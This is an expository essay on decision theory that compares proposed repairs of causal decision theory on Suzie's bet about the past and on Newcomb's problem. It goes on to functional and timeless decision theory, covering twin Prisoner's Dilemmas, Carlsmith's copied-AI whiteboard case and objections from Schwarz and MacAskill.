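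Selective CDT gives Suzie the same values as EDT does, but Sandgren and Williamson argue that it is not a form of EDT. They set a result aside because it is futile to try to bring it about, and the evidence an act provides plays no part in this. Taking both boxes is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty, and a follower of Selective CDT ignores that evidence. Ahmed thinks a causal theory has to count what would happen even in worlds that the agent knows aren't actual. Sandgren and Williamson answer that counterfactuals belong in the calculation of expected value, but that an agent may first use what she knows about the actual world to decide which results to include.

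Few people are certain that a result would break a law. Suppose Suzie is only 99% sure that P would determine her to lower her hand and that not-P would determine her to raise it. If the rule sets aside only results she is certain would break a law, it sets nothing aside and she raises her hand. If high confidence is enough, she lowers it, but then there must be a point at which a tiny drop in confidence reverses the advice. Sandgren and Williamson also consider requiring knowledge, and they leave the choice open. In defense of requiring certainty, they point out that without it a win is unlikely rather than impossible, and two-boxers already take unlikely wins seriously.

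Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, agrees that Selective CDT handles Ahmed's cases and respects compatibilism, but doubts that it recommends two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes a Newcomb problem in which the past and the laws guarantee that the forecast is right. Leaving with $1,001,000 would then violate the laws, as would taking one box and finding it empty. Under Selective CDT, we set both outcomes aside, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, and the theory recommends one-boxing.

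Ahmed makes a related argument, that every Newcomb problem is a lottery between a predictor who is certainly right and one who is certainly wrong. Sandgren and Williamson reply that "the predictor is right" isn't one of the states in their theory, because it doesn't fix what each act would lead to. This reply protects two-boxing in the ordinary problem, but it doesn't help when the laws guarantee that the forecast is correct. In that case, "the million is in the box" does fix what each act would lead to, and it rules out two-boxing.

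Another of Kment's counterexamples adds a coin to Suzie's bet. Somebody tossed it yesterday, out of her sight, and it had a 40% chance of landing heads. If Suzie raises her hand, she wins $1 if either P is true or the coin landed heads. If she lowers it, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. P is false whenever she raises her hand, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, a 40% chance. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins if the coin landed tails, a 60% chance, so she should lower it. But the coin makes both winning and losing lawful whatever she does, so on Kment's reading, Selective CDT sets nothing aside. If p is the probability of P, raising her hand is then worth 60p + 40 cents and lowering it only 60p cents.

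Selective CDT also fails to give the right answer in Betting on the Laws. Its inventors accept this and have suggested further changes to fix it, but Kment objects that two separate patches don't explain what the two bets have in common.

### Averaging the two theories

Kment's own theory is meant to give that explanation. When you deliberate, you should hold fixed every fact that your decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. If those facts rule an act out, there is no lawful world in which to see how well it would have gone. You should therefore evaluate each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts permit it. Kment proves that, when every term is defined, this amounts to a weighted average:

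value of an act = w × (its value under EDT, if the unaffected facts settle whether you do it) + (1 − w) × (its value under CDT, if they don't)

The weight w is the probability that the unaffected facts settle whether you do the act, given that they permit it. Suzie is certain of determinism, so her w is 1 and all the weight goes to evidential decision theory (EDT), which values lowering her hand at $1 and raising it at −$1.

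In Newcomb's problem the answer depends on what the agent believes about determinism. Here are Kment's figures for a predictor who is right 99% of the time, when the agent thinks it equally likely that the opaque box is full or empty:

| What the agent is certain of | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected facts settle her choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Unaffected facts don't settle her choice | $500,000 | $501,000 |

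An agent who is unsure averages the two rows. If w is the same for both options, one-boxing is better once w exceeds about 0.1%, so almost anyone who takes determinism seriously should take one box. Some other theorists favor one-boxing because of a logical link between the forecast and the agent's decision procedure, but this argument does not rely on that link. Two-boxers will find this result unacceptable. McNamara lists Kment among those who replace CDT instead of repairing it.

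The values also jump. Imagine an agent who thinks that the past gave one of her options a 99% chance, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. The second row of the table applies to her at each step, but once she becomes certain that the past settles her choice, the first row applies and two-boxing loses $490,000 of its value. Kment replies that the jump has an ordinary explanation. An act's value depends on how likely the million is on the assumption that the unaffected facts permit the act, and that probability jumps too. She learns nothing from the assumption while both acts are permitted, but when only one is, assuming that it is two-boxing amounts to assuming that she two-boxes.

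Kment also has to restrict the dominance argument, but thinks Suzie's case gives an independent reason to do so, since raising her hand dominates there. In the restricted version, an agent may use the argument only if each state has the same probability whether she assumes that the facts permit one act or the other.

A harder result to accept concerns a law L that you are 70% sure is true. You must affirm or deny L and care only about being right. You know that exactly one of these messages is true, and you know the chance of each:

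- L is true, and the past determines that you will deny it (60%).
- L is true, and the past determines that you will affirm it (10%).
- L is false, and nothing determines what you will do (30%).

The facts allow you to affirm L only if the second or third message is true, which gives you one chance in four of being right. They allow you to deny L only if the first or third is true, which gives you one chance in three. On Kment's theory you should therefore deny L. In Kment's version of the case, affirming L is no evidence about whether it is true, so a follower of EDT would affirm it and expect to be right 70% of the time. Kment finds the verdict of his theory plausible on reflection. But the complaint against ordinary CDT was that its followers bet against laws they believe in and can't affect, and Kment's followers do the same here.

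### Letting the situation decide what stays fixed

McNamara keeps CDT's formula but changes how we read its counterfactuals. His first example, from the philosopher W. V. Quine, is whether Caesar would have used nuclear weapons or catapults if he had fought in Korea. Either answer can be right, depending on whether the conversation is about modern weapons or Roman ones, and a rule about small miracles doesn't determine which is right.

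Another example, due to Sidney Morgenbesser, involves an indeterministic coin toss. You decline a bet on heads while the coin is in the air, and it lands heads. Most people agree that you would have won if you had accepted. They hold the result fixed, although it came after your choice, because the result is at issue and your choice did not affect it.

McNamara turns this into a constraint. When we ask what would have happened if you had acted differently, we may consider only worlds in which the questions made salient by the situation keep their actual answers. In Betting on the Laws, the salient question is whether L is true. If it is, it would have been true whichever bet you took, so you should bet on it. In Newcomb's problem, we can take the question to be whether the million is in the box. With the answer fixed, two-boxing is $1,000 better.

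McNamara holds that his theory also gives the right answer about bets on the past, which is that Suzie should lower her hand. If P is purely about the ancient world, the constraint gives this answer when the salient question is whether the laws hold, because we then hold the laws fixed and the past varies with her choice, as on Dorr's account. But if the salient question is whether P is true, we hold P fixed, and raising her hand is $9 better. We can't hold both P and the laws fixed, because there is no possible world where P is true, the laws hold and she raises her hand.

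The verdict therefore depends on which question is salient, and Billy's offer seems to raise both. A follower of the theory needs a reason to put the laws first other than that doing so gives the answer we want. McNamara accepts that some counterfactuals have no definite truth value, because more than one way of comparing worlds may fit the salient questions.

### Dependence without causation

The philosopher Brian Hedden accepts that either the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted differently. He thinks a decision theory should evaluate an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, whether or not the act would cause it. This is close to Dorr's position, although McNamara classes Hedden's proposal as a new theory rather than a version of CDT.

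Kment describes a case that shows why someone might base decisions on counterfactuals rather than causes. If either you or Mary presses a button today, the world will improve tomorrow, and only the first press has any effect. You know that Mary will press hers tonight. If you press yours this afternoon, you will cause the improvement, but it would have happened anyway, so you have no reason to press unless you want the credit. An agent who chose whatever was most likely to cause good results would still have to press, but one who asked what would happen if she didn't press would not.

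Under Hedden's rule, Suzie lowers her hand if the counterfactuals keep the laws and let the past vary, but raises it if they use Lewis's miracles. In the usual Newcomb problem, she takes both boxes on either account, because the contents of the box would be the same whatever she chose.

Kment rewords the bet to show a problem with letting the past vary. In the new version, Billy specifies the actual state of the universe at noon yesterday in complete detail. He and Suzie then bet on whether the laws lead from the state he specified to her lowering her hand, with the same payoffs as before. If she had chosen differently, yesterday's state would have been slightly different, but the laws would still lead from the state Billy specified to the same outcome. Her choice therefore no longer affects the answer to the bet, and raising her hand is again $9 better. Raising it seems just as foolish as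 in the original bet, because she is still certain to lose a dollar by doing so.

### Blaming the theory of supposition

Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, argues that some apparent counterexamples to CDT are really problems for theories of what it is to suppose that you act. Someone offers you a bet on a fair coin that will win you $100 if it lands heads and lose you $50 if it lands tails. An oracle who can see the future tells you that it will land tails. On one common approach, we suppose that you bet and then use the coin's chances:

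0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25

CDT then recommends a bet that you know you will lose. To prevent this, Gallow requires that when we suppose you choose differently, we hold fixed every fact that your choice doesn't causally affect. Your bet doesn't affect the coin, so the coin would still land tails, and the bet is worth −$50.

The same constraint holds the contents of the opaque box fixed in Newcomb's problem, and the agent takes both boxes. In Suzie's case, it holds the ancient past fixed, and she should raise her hand. But her choice doesn't affect the laws either, so the constraint holds them fixed too. No possible world combines that past and those laws with a different act, so the constraint needs a theory of counterfactuals that lets us suppose all three together. McNamara counts Gallow among those who answer Ahmed with a new theory of that kind.

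Gallow also suggests why the causal answer can look foolish. In one example, two boxes hold equal amounts of money. Each holds $100 if a perfectly accurate predictor forecast that you would take the left box, and $10 if it forecast that you would take the right. Under EDT, you should pay up to $90 to take the left box. A friend who could see inside both boxes would think you were wasting that money, since the right box holds just as much. Gallow thinks the left box is tempting because we confuse controlling what we will believe about the money with controlling how much there is.

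One could likewise say that by lowering her hand Suzie gives herself reason to believe P but doesn't make P true. The friend's point of view is less help here, though, because a friend who knew both P and the laws would know that Suzie wasn't going to raise her hand, and that no lawful world contains the $10 she is supposedly giving up.

### Beliefs that move during deliberation

Elga's proof concerns an agent who starts two problems with the same probabilities. Fusco replies that they may differ by the time she acts, because the prizes affect what she expects to do, which affects what she thinks a predictor foresaw.

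Fusco's example takes place in New Jersey. You live in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if the forecast was that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it was that you would go. You begin 75% sure that you will stay:

- Hoboken: 0.75 × $10 = $7.50
- Secaucus: 0.25 × $15 = $3.75

Staying looks better, but suppose you get on the bus anyway. As you become more confident that you will reach Secaucus, you also become more confident that the predictor foresaw it. Once your confidence passes 40%, Secaucus is the better choice. By the time you arrive, you expect to find $15 and think you chose well, as you would have if you had stayed.

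In a second problem with different payments, a predictor has put $20 in your bank account if it predicted you would stay, and you get $5 if you go to Secaucus. This is a Newcomb problem, and going is $5 better whatever you believe. An agent with the same starting beliefs can therefore stay in Hoboken in the first problem and go to Secaucus in the second without breaking any rule of CDT.

According to Fusco, Elga's agent can do likewise. She can raise her hand to affirm the deterministic laws, and as she raises it she grows more confident that those laws predicted it. She can keep her hand down in the Newcomb problem about the past. If she faces both problems at once, her choice depends on the stakes. Suppose keeping her hand down brings her $1,000, and she also gets a prize for being right about the laws. She should raise her hand if the prize is $2,000 and keep it down if the prize is $100.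 Suzie's bet has the structure of Newcomb's problem, so on this theory Suzie still raises her hand.

Brian Skyrms, who developed the theory of deliberation that Fusco adapts, lets an agent move only toward options that look better than average at the time, so his agent stays in Hoboken for the $10. Fusco allows her to take a bus ride that looks like a mistake at first. Gallow thinks CDT is flawed because its advice can depend on the agent's predictions in this way, and an irrational choice shouldn't become rational just because someone makes it.

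Beliefs that shift may also not be enough to escape Elga's proof. If the agent becomes almost sure that she will raise her hand, but still thinks that the past doesn't depend on her hand, every line of the proof applies to her new probabilities, and denying the laws looks at least as good as affirming them. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different, and argues that an agent can deliberate without settling this. That seems right about the bus ride, where the money doesn't depend on which laws are true, but it is less convincing when she is betting on the laws themselves.

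### Options and control

The proposals disagree about Suzie even where they agree about Newcomb's problem:

| Proposal | Suzie's bet | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sandgren and Williamson | Lower her hand | Both boxes, unless the laws guarantee the forecast |
| Kment | Lower her hand | One box, unless she is almost certain that nothing settles her choice |
| McNamara | Lower her hand | Both boxes |
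| Hedden | Lower it if the past would differ, raise it if the laws would | Both boxes |
| Gallow | Raise her hand, if the past stays fixed | Both boxes |
| Fusco | Raise her hand | Both boxes |

All six would give advice to an agent who believes that her act is determined. The main alternative is Joyce's view, which Kment describes as saying that an agent should ignore the states in which her act is determined, because she has no real choice in them. Kment objects with a bet on determinism itself. If determinism is true, betting on it wins $1,000,000 and betting against it loses $1,000,000. If it is false, betting on it wins nothing and betting against it wins $1. An agent who ignored the states in which determinism is true would bet against it to win $1, even if she were almost certain that she would lose $1,000,000.

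The six don't share one account of what makes an option real. Sandgren and Williamson grant that Simone is able to make her bet, in the sense many compatibilists mean, but deny that this ability gives her any reason to use it when she could win only if a law of nature were broken. McNamara assumes that an agent whose acts are determined can see herself as free in some non-trivial sense. Kment takes no side between compatibilists and incompatibilists, but suggests that the past might determine an act by determining that the agent makes a genuine decision to perform it.

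Fusco thinks what matters is the agent's ability to raise, at will, her confidence that she will perform either act. Even if one act is impossible, she can choose which one she will have reason to believe is impossible. This resembles Ismael's idea that a decision is a self-fulfilling prediction. Gallow wants the agent to have control over the world as well as her beliefs, but holds that free choices have causes and can be predicted from the past.

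Hedden's view gives the agent the most unusual kind of control. On this view, the past depends on what Suzie does, although she doesn't cause it. Compatibilists used this weak ability against the consequence argument, and Hedden's view applies it to choosing a bet. McNamara's theory gives her the same ability whenever the laws are held fixed. Sandgren and Williamson's Selective CDT doesn't need it. Under their theory, Suzie can lower her hand and collect her dollar while believing that P is entirely outside her control, because she gives up only a $10 prize that she was never going to win.

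## Control over copies, predictors and the past

The repairs to causal decision theory (CDT) treat a decision as one event, such as Suzie's raising her hand. But a program can run on two machines, so one decision can take effect in two places. If an agent can control an outcome by settling it, without changing it, the agent may also control what its copy does, or even a forecast somebody made yesterday by running its code.

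### Playing against a copy

The Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents, in which proof search leads to cooperation, is also Soares and Fallenstein's objection to CDT. The agents are deterministic and can't communicate. Each knows that the other is identical and cares only about its own payoff:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

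A follower of CDT treats the other agent's move as settled, because nothing she does can cause it. If p is the probability that the other agent cooperates, she compares:

- Cooperate: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p
- Defect: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 1 = 2p + 1

Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. Both agents reason this way, so both defect and get 1.

An agent that reasons about the program both agents run has only two results to compare. Each agent gets 2 if the program returns "cooperate" and 1 if it returns "defect", so the agent cooperates. It ignores the payoffs of 3 and 0 because they require the agents to make different moves, and two runs of the same program on the same inputs always return the same move.

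Soares and Fallenstein draw a graph for each way of reasoning. A is the agent's move, O is the other agent's move, U is the agent's payoff and A() is the output of the algorithm they share:

```
   Causal graph            Logical graph

                               A()
                              /   \
                             v     v
   A       O                 A     O
    \     /                   \   /
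     v   v                     v v
       U                        U
```

To evaluate a move on the causal graph, we set A directly and follow its arrows, which lead only to U. On the logical graph, we set A(), which determines both moves.

Many decision theorists think it is rational to defect in a prisoner's dilemma even against a copy of oneself. Yudkowsky and Soares credit David Lewis with showing in 1979 that this case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The copy's move corresponds to the prediction, so anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has the same reason to defect against the copy.

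### The decision as the output of a computation

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) uses an example of two calculators to explain why a graph might need a node for an algorithm's output. One calculator is in Mongolia and the other is on Neptune, and both are about to multiply 678 by 987. You know the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, but not which. You examine every part of both machines and find that they work.

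You should still be 50% confident that the Mongolian screen will show 669,186, and 50% confident that the one on Neptune will show 669,168. But you shouldn't be 25% confident that both will happen, because you know the screens will match. If the graph contained only physical causes, then once you had examined both machines, seeing one screen would give you no more information about the other. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the product of the two numbers, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents our uncertainty about the calculation, which behaves like uncertainty about a common cause. He doesn't mean that the abstract number physically affects the screens.

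In timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of a computation that may run in several places. It works out how good the whole world would be for each possible output and returns the output that leads to the best world. Wei Dai reached the same idea independently in updateless decision theory (UDT). In the usual form of UDT, an agent chooses a policy, a rule that gives an action for every observation it might make, and evaluates that policy as if it hadn't yet observed anything.

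Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, has almost the same formula as CDT:

```
CDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(ACT = a))
FDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))
```

V is the value of the outcome and E is its expected value. The operator "do" sets one node of the graph and updates only what lies downstream of it. In CDT this node is the agent's physical act, while in FDT it is the decision function's output for the agent's beliefs P, graph G and observations x. Yudkowsky and Soares use the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between a type and its tokens. A word that appears twice on a page is one type with two tokens. A CDT agent imagines a different token, this one act, while an FDT agent imagines a different output for the type wherever it occurs.

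In functional decision theory (FDT), whatever would differ if an agent's decision function had a different output "subjunctively depends" on that output. Similarly, if a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the display, because she would have written something else if it had shown something else. But if that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither color depends on the other, and the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green. FDT treats Newcomb's problem and the smoker's lesion differently for this reason. The predictor works out what the agent's decision function will return, so the prediction depends on that output, but the lesion doesn't. A follower of FDT therefore takes one box and also smokes.

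### Writing on a distant whiteboard

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this deserves to be called control. In his example, the authorities copy a deterministic AI system and put the two copies far apart in identical simulated rooms. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself.

If you are one of the copies and want particular words to appear on the other's whiteboard, you only have to write them on your own. Whatever you write, for any reason, will appear there too. If someone offered you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you would fail. Carlsmith concludes that you control what your copy writes, although no signal passes between you, and that it would be crazy to take the thousand.

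He also objects to the numbers that a follower of CDT uses. If she is 99% sure that her copy will take the thousand, she values sending the million at $10,000, because she sees a 1% chance of receiving a million. But she knows that if she sends the million, she will receive a million, so $10,000 isn't what she should expect from sending it.

Carlsmith then extends the argument to the past. Suppose the copying takes place on Monday and the choice on Friday. Your state on Monday and the rules of the simulation already settle what you will do. According to the consequence argument, you therefore have no choice on Friday. Carlsmith starts from the compatibilist view that you do have a choice, and infers that in the sense that matters in practice, you choose what your state on Monday was going to lead to. You could test this by finding an untouched copy of that state and running it, because it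 would do whatever you had done. You wouldn't have changed anything about Monday, but Carlsmith points out that nobody in a deterministic world can change the future either. (Ahmed drew a similar parallel between Suzie's bet on the past and Newcomb's problem.)

Compatibilism doesn't by itself imply that you control your copy's choice. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if you had acted differently on Friday, Monday would have been the same and a small miracle would have occurred in your machine. Your copy's machine would have run normally, so your copy would still have made its original choice. To conclude that you control your copy, Carlsmith also needs the claim that we should ignore such miracles when we choose. His best support for this claim is that the whiteboards never differ.

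### Which one is you

Soares agrees with Carlsmith about what to do, but thinks this kind of control seems magical because "you" is used for a single body. He holds that if two copies are in identical rooms and will see exactly the same things, there is no further fact about which of them is you. On this view, you are in both places, so you don't need any power to act at a distance.

Complete copies are rare, though. A predictor who can tell that you will take one box usually can't tell what you would draw on a whiteboard. Soares therefore distinguishes a whole person from the small part of her reasoning that handles a simple decision. His example is a stag hunt, a game in which two players do best if they hunt a stag together, but either can safely catch a hare alone. Both may do the same short calculation and decide to hunt the stag. That calculation governs both players' choices without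 giving either player control over the other. The two would probably fail to make matching drawings that would amuse a child, because a drawing depends on much more of each person than the calculation does.

For this reason Soares denies that he himself can control the past. His decision procedure controls what happens after each time it runs, and a predictor may have run it long before he was offered any boxes.

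Carlsmith replies that he identifies with his whole self. Even if a squid-like creature ten light-years away ran his decision algorithm, it would still seem to him that he was controlling something other than himself. He also asks whether Soares doesn't control the output of his own algorithm. Soares answers that the algorithm controls him, because he can't make it return anything but the option it calculates to be best.

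Some of this disagreement is about words, as both sides recognize, but what `agent()` controls depends on what "the agent" means. If it means the program, then the agent settles what happens wherever the program runs, including inside a predictor. If it means one machine running the program, then the agent settles only what that machine does, and the other machine settles its own output by the same steps.

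### A free choice and a fixed past

Chris Leong, in *Decisions*, traces the difficulty to three claims that can't all be true:

- Our choices are not settled before we make them.
- When we choose, the past and present are fixed independently of our choice.
- Each state of a person's brain leads to only one choice.

Two possible choices would each need a different brain state, but the brain state is part of the present that we are supposed to hold fixed. Leong thinks the evidence supports the claim that different choices need different brain states, and gives up the claim that our choices are not settled beforehand. The actual world then contains only one choice. To compare it with others, we have to imagine a complete universe for each one, with a past that leads to it.

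If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is perfect, there is one universe in which the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000, and another in which it takes both and gets $1,000. Leong suggests imagining someone who stands outside both universes and picks one. This person would pick the universe with the million. Nobody inside the universes has predicted this choice, so we can still think of it in the ordinary way, as free and independent of the past.

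Leong admits that the argument isn't conclusive. If the box is full in one universe and empty in the other, the agent doesn't face the same situation in both, so the comparison is less clearly fair. Lewis would also say that holding the past fixed needn't be a mistake, since a local miracle lets the same brain state come before a different choice.

Consistency also doesn't determine which past we should pair with each choice. A universe in which the smoker refrains can be consistent whether or not she has the lesion. Leong acknowledges that the description of Newcomb's problem already contains the information needed to construct its two universes.

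### Whether this is only correlation

Perhaps your choice is only evidence of what your copy will do, as a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm. Someone who thinks this can still cooperate, because under evidential decision theory (EDT) cooperating only has to be good news. Schwarz mentions in *A dutch book against CDT?* that some philosophers reject even this reasoning, because they think a deliberating person should regard her own acts as evidentially independent of the past.

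Ignoring the correlation can lead to bad decisions. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death has perfectly predicted whether he will stay or flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting in the city it predicted. For $1 he can buy a truly random coin, and if he lets it decide, he has a 50% chance of escaping. A follower of CDT would turn it down, because he treats Death's location as independent of his choice and so calculates that he has at least an even chance without the coin. This is a strong objection to CDT, but it doesn't show that the man controls where Death goes, since a follower of EDT would buy the coin too.

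Schwarz defends the opposite view in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and calls FDT's advice in the twin case and several others "insane". In his version of the twin case, two prisoners each serve five years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Schwarz thinks a selfish prisoner should confess, and that this is one of many situations in which people would be better off if they were irrational. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

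He adds that designers who want successful agents could make them care about one another. If each prisoner cared about the other's sentence as much as her own, staying silent would be at least as good as confessing whatever the other did, and a follower of CDT could stay silent. But this changes the prisoners' aims, so it doesn't settle what two selfish copies should do.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the charge that their agents are deluded about what they control. They point out that a determined follower of CDT decides by imagining several acts, though she will perform only one. They argue that any principled objection to the idea that an agent controls her decision type is also an objection to the idea that a determined agent controls her decision token. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* answers that CDT doesn't require a determined agent to hold fixed the initial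 conditions that determine her act, so she never has to imagine that those conditions determine one act and that she performs another. This answer seems right, because on both Lewis's account and Dorr's, a different act occurs in some possible world, whereas no possible world contains a different output from the same program on the same input.

Yudkowsky's 2010 account of control also counts against saying that you control your copy. As with the lamp, he holds that agents determine outcomes without changing them. He applies this to Martin Gardner's version of Newcomb's problem, in which you win a million dollars if a large number written on a piece of paper is prime. The predictor chose a prime only if it predicted you would take one box. Gardner said nobody can turn a composite number into a prime by an act of will. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that nobody can change their own decision either.

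But he reserves "control" for a relation between two parts of the world. On his account, one part can't control another that always does what it would do if left alone. A copy in a sealed room does what it would have done if left alone, so by this test you don't control it. It would be more accurate to say that the computation you both run determines what each of you does.

### Whether the copy controls you

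If you can put words on your copy's whiteboard by writing on your own, your copy can put words on yours in the same way. Carlsmith accepts this and says that, since you are each equally the other's puppet, neither of you is really a puppet.

Most control runs in one direction, as when a pilot steers a drone. A controller such as a thermostat also corrects for disturbances. If a cosmic ray made your copy press the wrong button, your reasoning wouldn't respond to the error and you couldn't correct it, though you would still have settled what the shared program returned.

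The arrows in the logical graph run from the algorithm down to the two moves, which makes the algorithm the controller and puts the two agents side by side beneath it. Yudkowsky and Soares say they treat the decision function as a separate thing only to simplify the explanation, and they take no position on what kind of thing it is. The arrows therefore can't show that one copy has a power the other lacks.

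Predictors differ from twins in that the forecast depends on the agent, but the agent's choice doesn't depend on the forecast. If a predictor studies the agent's code, giving the agent different code beforehand would have changed the forecast, but a mistake by the predictor would not have changed the agent's choice. Soares accepts that if a predictor looks at you and copies your answer, you do control the predictor.

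The objection affects what we call the relation more than what the twins should do. If payoffs of 3 and 0 are impossible, 2 is better than 1, whether or not either twin controls the other.

### A copy that matches 80% of the time

Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs above:

| | Same move (80%) | Opposite move (20%) | Expected payoff |
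|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1.4 |

Cooperating is better if the opponent matches the agent's move more than 75% of the time. In the logical graph for this case, the opponent's move depends on the agent's algorithm and a random variable X.

But an agent can't draw this graph just from knowing that the moves match 80% of the time. Two strangers might also match 80% of the time because they grew up in the same town. A follower of EDT would still use the same table, but a follower of FDT would go back to comparing 2p with 2p + 1, and defect, unless she thought the stranger's move depended on her decision function.

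Soares and Fallenstein don't know how an agent should decide which graph is correct. The agent would have to recognize disguised copies of its own algorithm, and also work out how a different output would affect algorithms that are only similar to its own or that use a rough model of the agent.

William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that this leaves FDT without clear advice even in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and that the predictor knows only where you are from. The predictor isn't running anything like your algorithm, so a follower of FDT would apparently take both boxes. But the usual case for one-boxing doesn't depend on how the predictor works. The AI researcher Abram Demski suggested that supporters of FDT could accept two-boxing here, but MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose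 much of its motivation. He adds that if a mere statistical cause were turned into a predictor by tiny steps, one of those steps would have to reverse FDT's advice.

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and no sign whenever ours does. If "−" means "negative" in that country, the calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, but if "−" means "positive" there, it does exactly what ours does. He thinks no fact about the machine itself determines which description is correct.

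The calculator example is a problem for theories that require the *same* algorithm, but an agent may not need one. A predictor that reliably wrote down the opposite of your choice would be just as useful to you if you knew about the reversal. Slepnev's proof search doesn't require the same algorithm either, since in `world2()` it needs only a proof that two programs return the same number.

For physical objects the difficulty is harder to avoid, because almost any complicated process can be interpreted as a computation under a strange enough encoding. MacAskill asks what would follow if part of the American economy happened to match the FDT algorithm under some interpretation. An agent imagining a different choice would apparently have to imagine a different economy too. FDT therefore needs a rule to exclude such interpretations.

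### What else would have been different

Even if we know where the algorithm runs, we still have to suppose that it returned something it can't return. Schwarz points out that mathematicians who suppose something impossible, such as a largest prime number, accept everything that follows, including contradictions. If we did the same with FDT's output in Newcomb's problem, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. He also asks how much else we should hold fixed when we suppose that FDT gave a different answer to this problem, including whether its answers to other problems should stay the same.

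He would rather the agent suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box, which is at least possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, that the agent should imagine using a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor forecast what her *actual* function would return, so she would also have to imagine a different forecast about that function, which brings back the original difficulty.

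They say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a good theory of counterpossibles, but they consider this a technical problem rather than a philosophical one. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be impossible for it to be false. Similarly, Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that a TDT agent imagines impossible worlds without yet knowing which of them are impossible. This approach helps only until the agent learns what it will do.

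Huang and Wen's 2026 logic and the 2025 theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still leave open whether a copy would have moved differently if the agent had.

### Seeing the result before choosing

The idea of controlling the past is hardest to accept when the agent can see what has already happened. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor put in the million only if it predicted that the agent would take one box on seeing both full. When the agent sees the million, followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes because doing so gets them an extra $1,000. A follower of FDT leaves the $1,000, because if her decision function returned "both boxes" on seeing both full, the predictor would probably have left one of them empty.

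Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a case from Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds you dying in the desert. She will take you to the city only if she believes you will pay her $1,000 when you get there. She can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, followers of CDT and EDT would see no reason to pay, so the driver usually leaves them behind. Followers of FDT pay. Soares argues that if the driver has judged correctly, reaching the city and then not paying is as impossible as defecting while your copy cooperates.

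MacAskill's counterexample is more extreme. You must take one of two open boxes. You can see a bomb in the left box, and it will burn you to death if you take that box. Taking the right box costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she predicted you would take the right box.

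FDT recommends taking the left-hand box. If your algorithm returned "left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "left" too, there would be no bomb, and you would save $100. MacAskill thinks that someone who knows exactly what the outcome of each option will be should take the better one.

An engineer who expects an agent to face this predictor has reason to design the agent to take the left-hand box, because it would almost never find a bomb there. But that doesn't help the rare agent that does find one. Schwarz makes the same distinction about blackmail. People known to be unwilling to pay rarely receive threats, but someone who has already received one can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

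Schwarz also gives a case in which a decision by the agent's father replaces the prediction. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, while a follower of CDT in his position stays childless and has a better life. A supporter of FDT could accept this verdict for the same reason as with the transparent boxes, since a family that always decided against having children would never have produced him.
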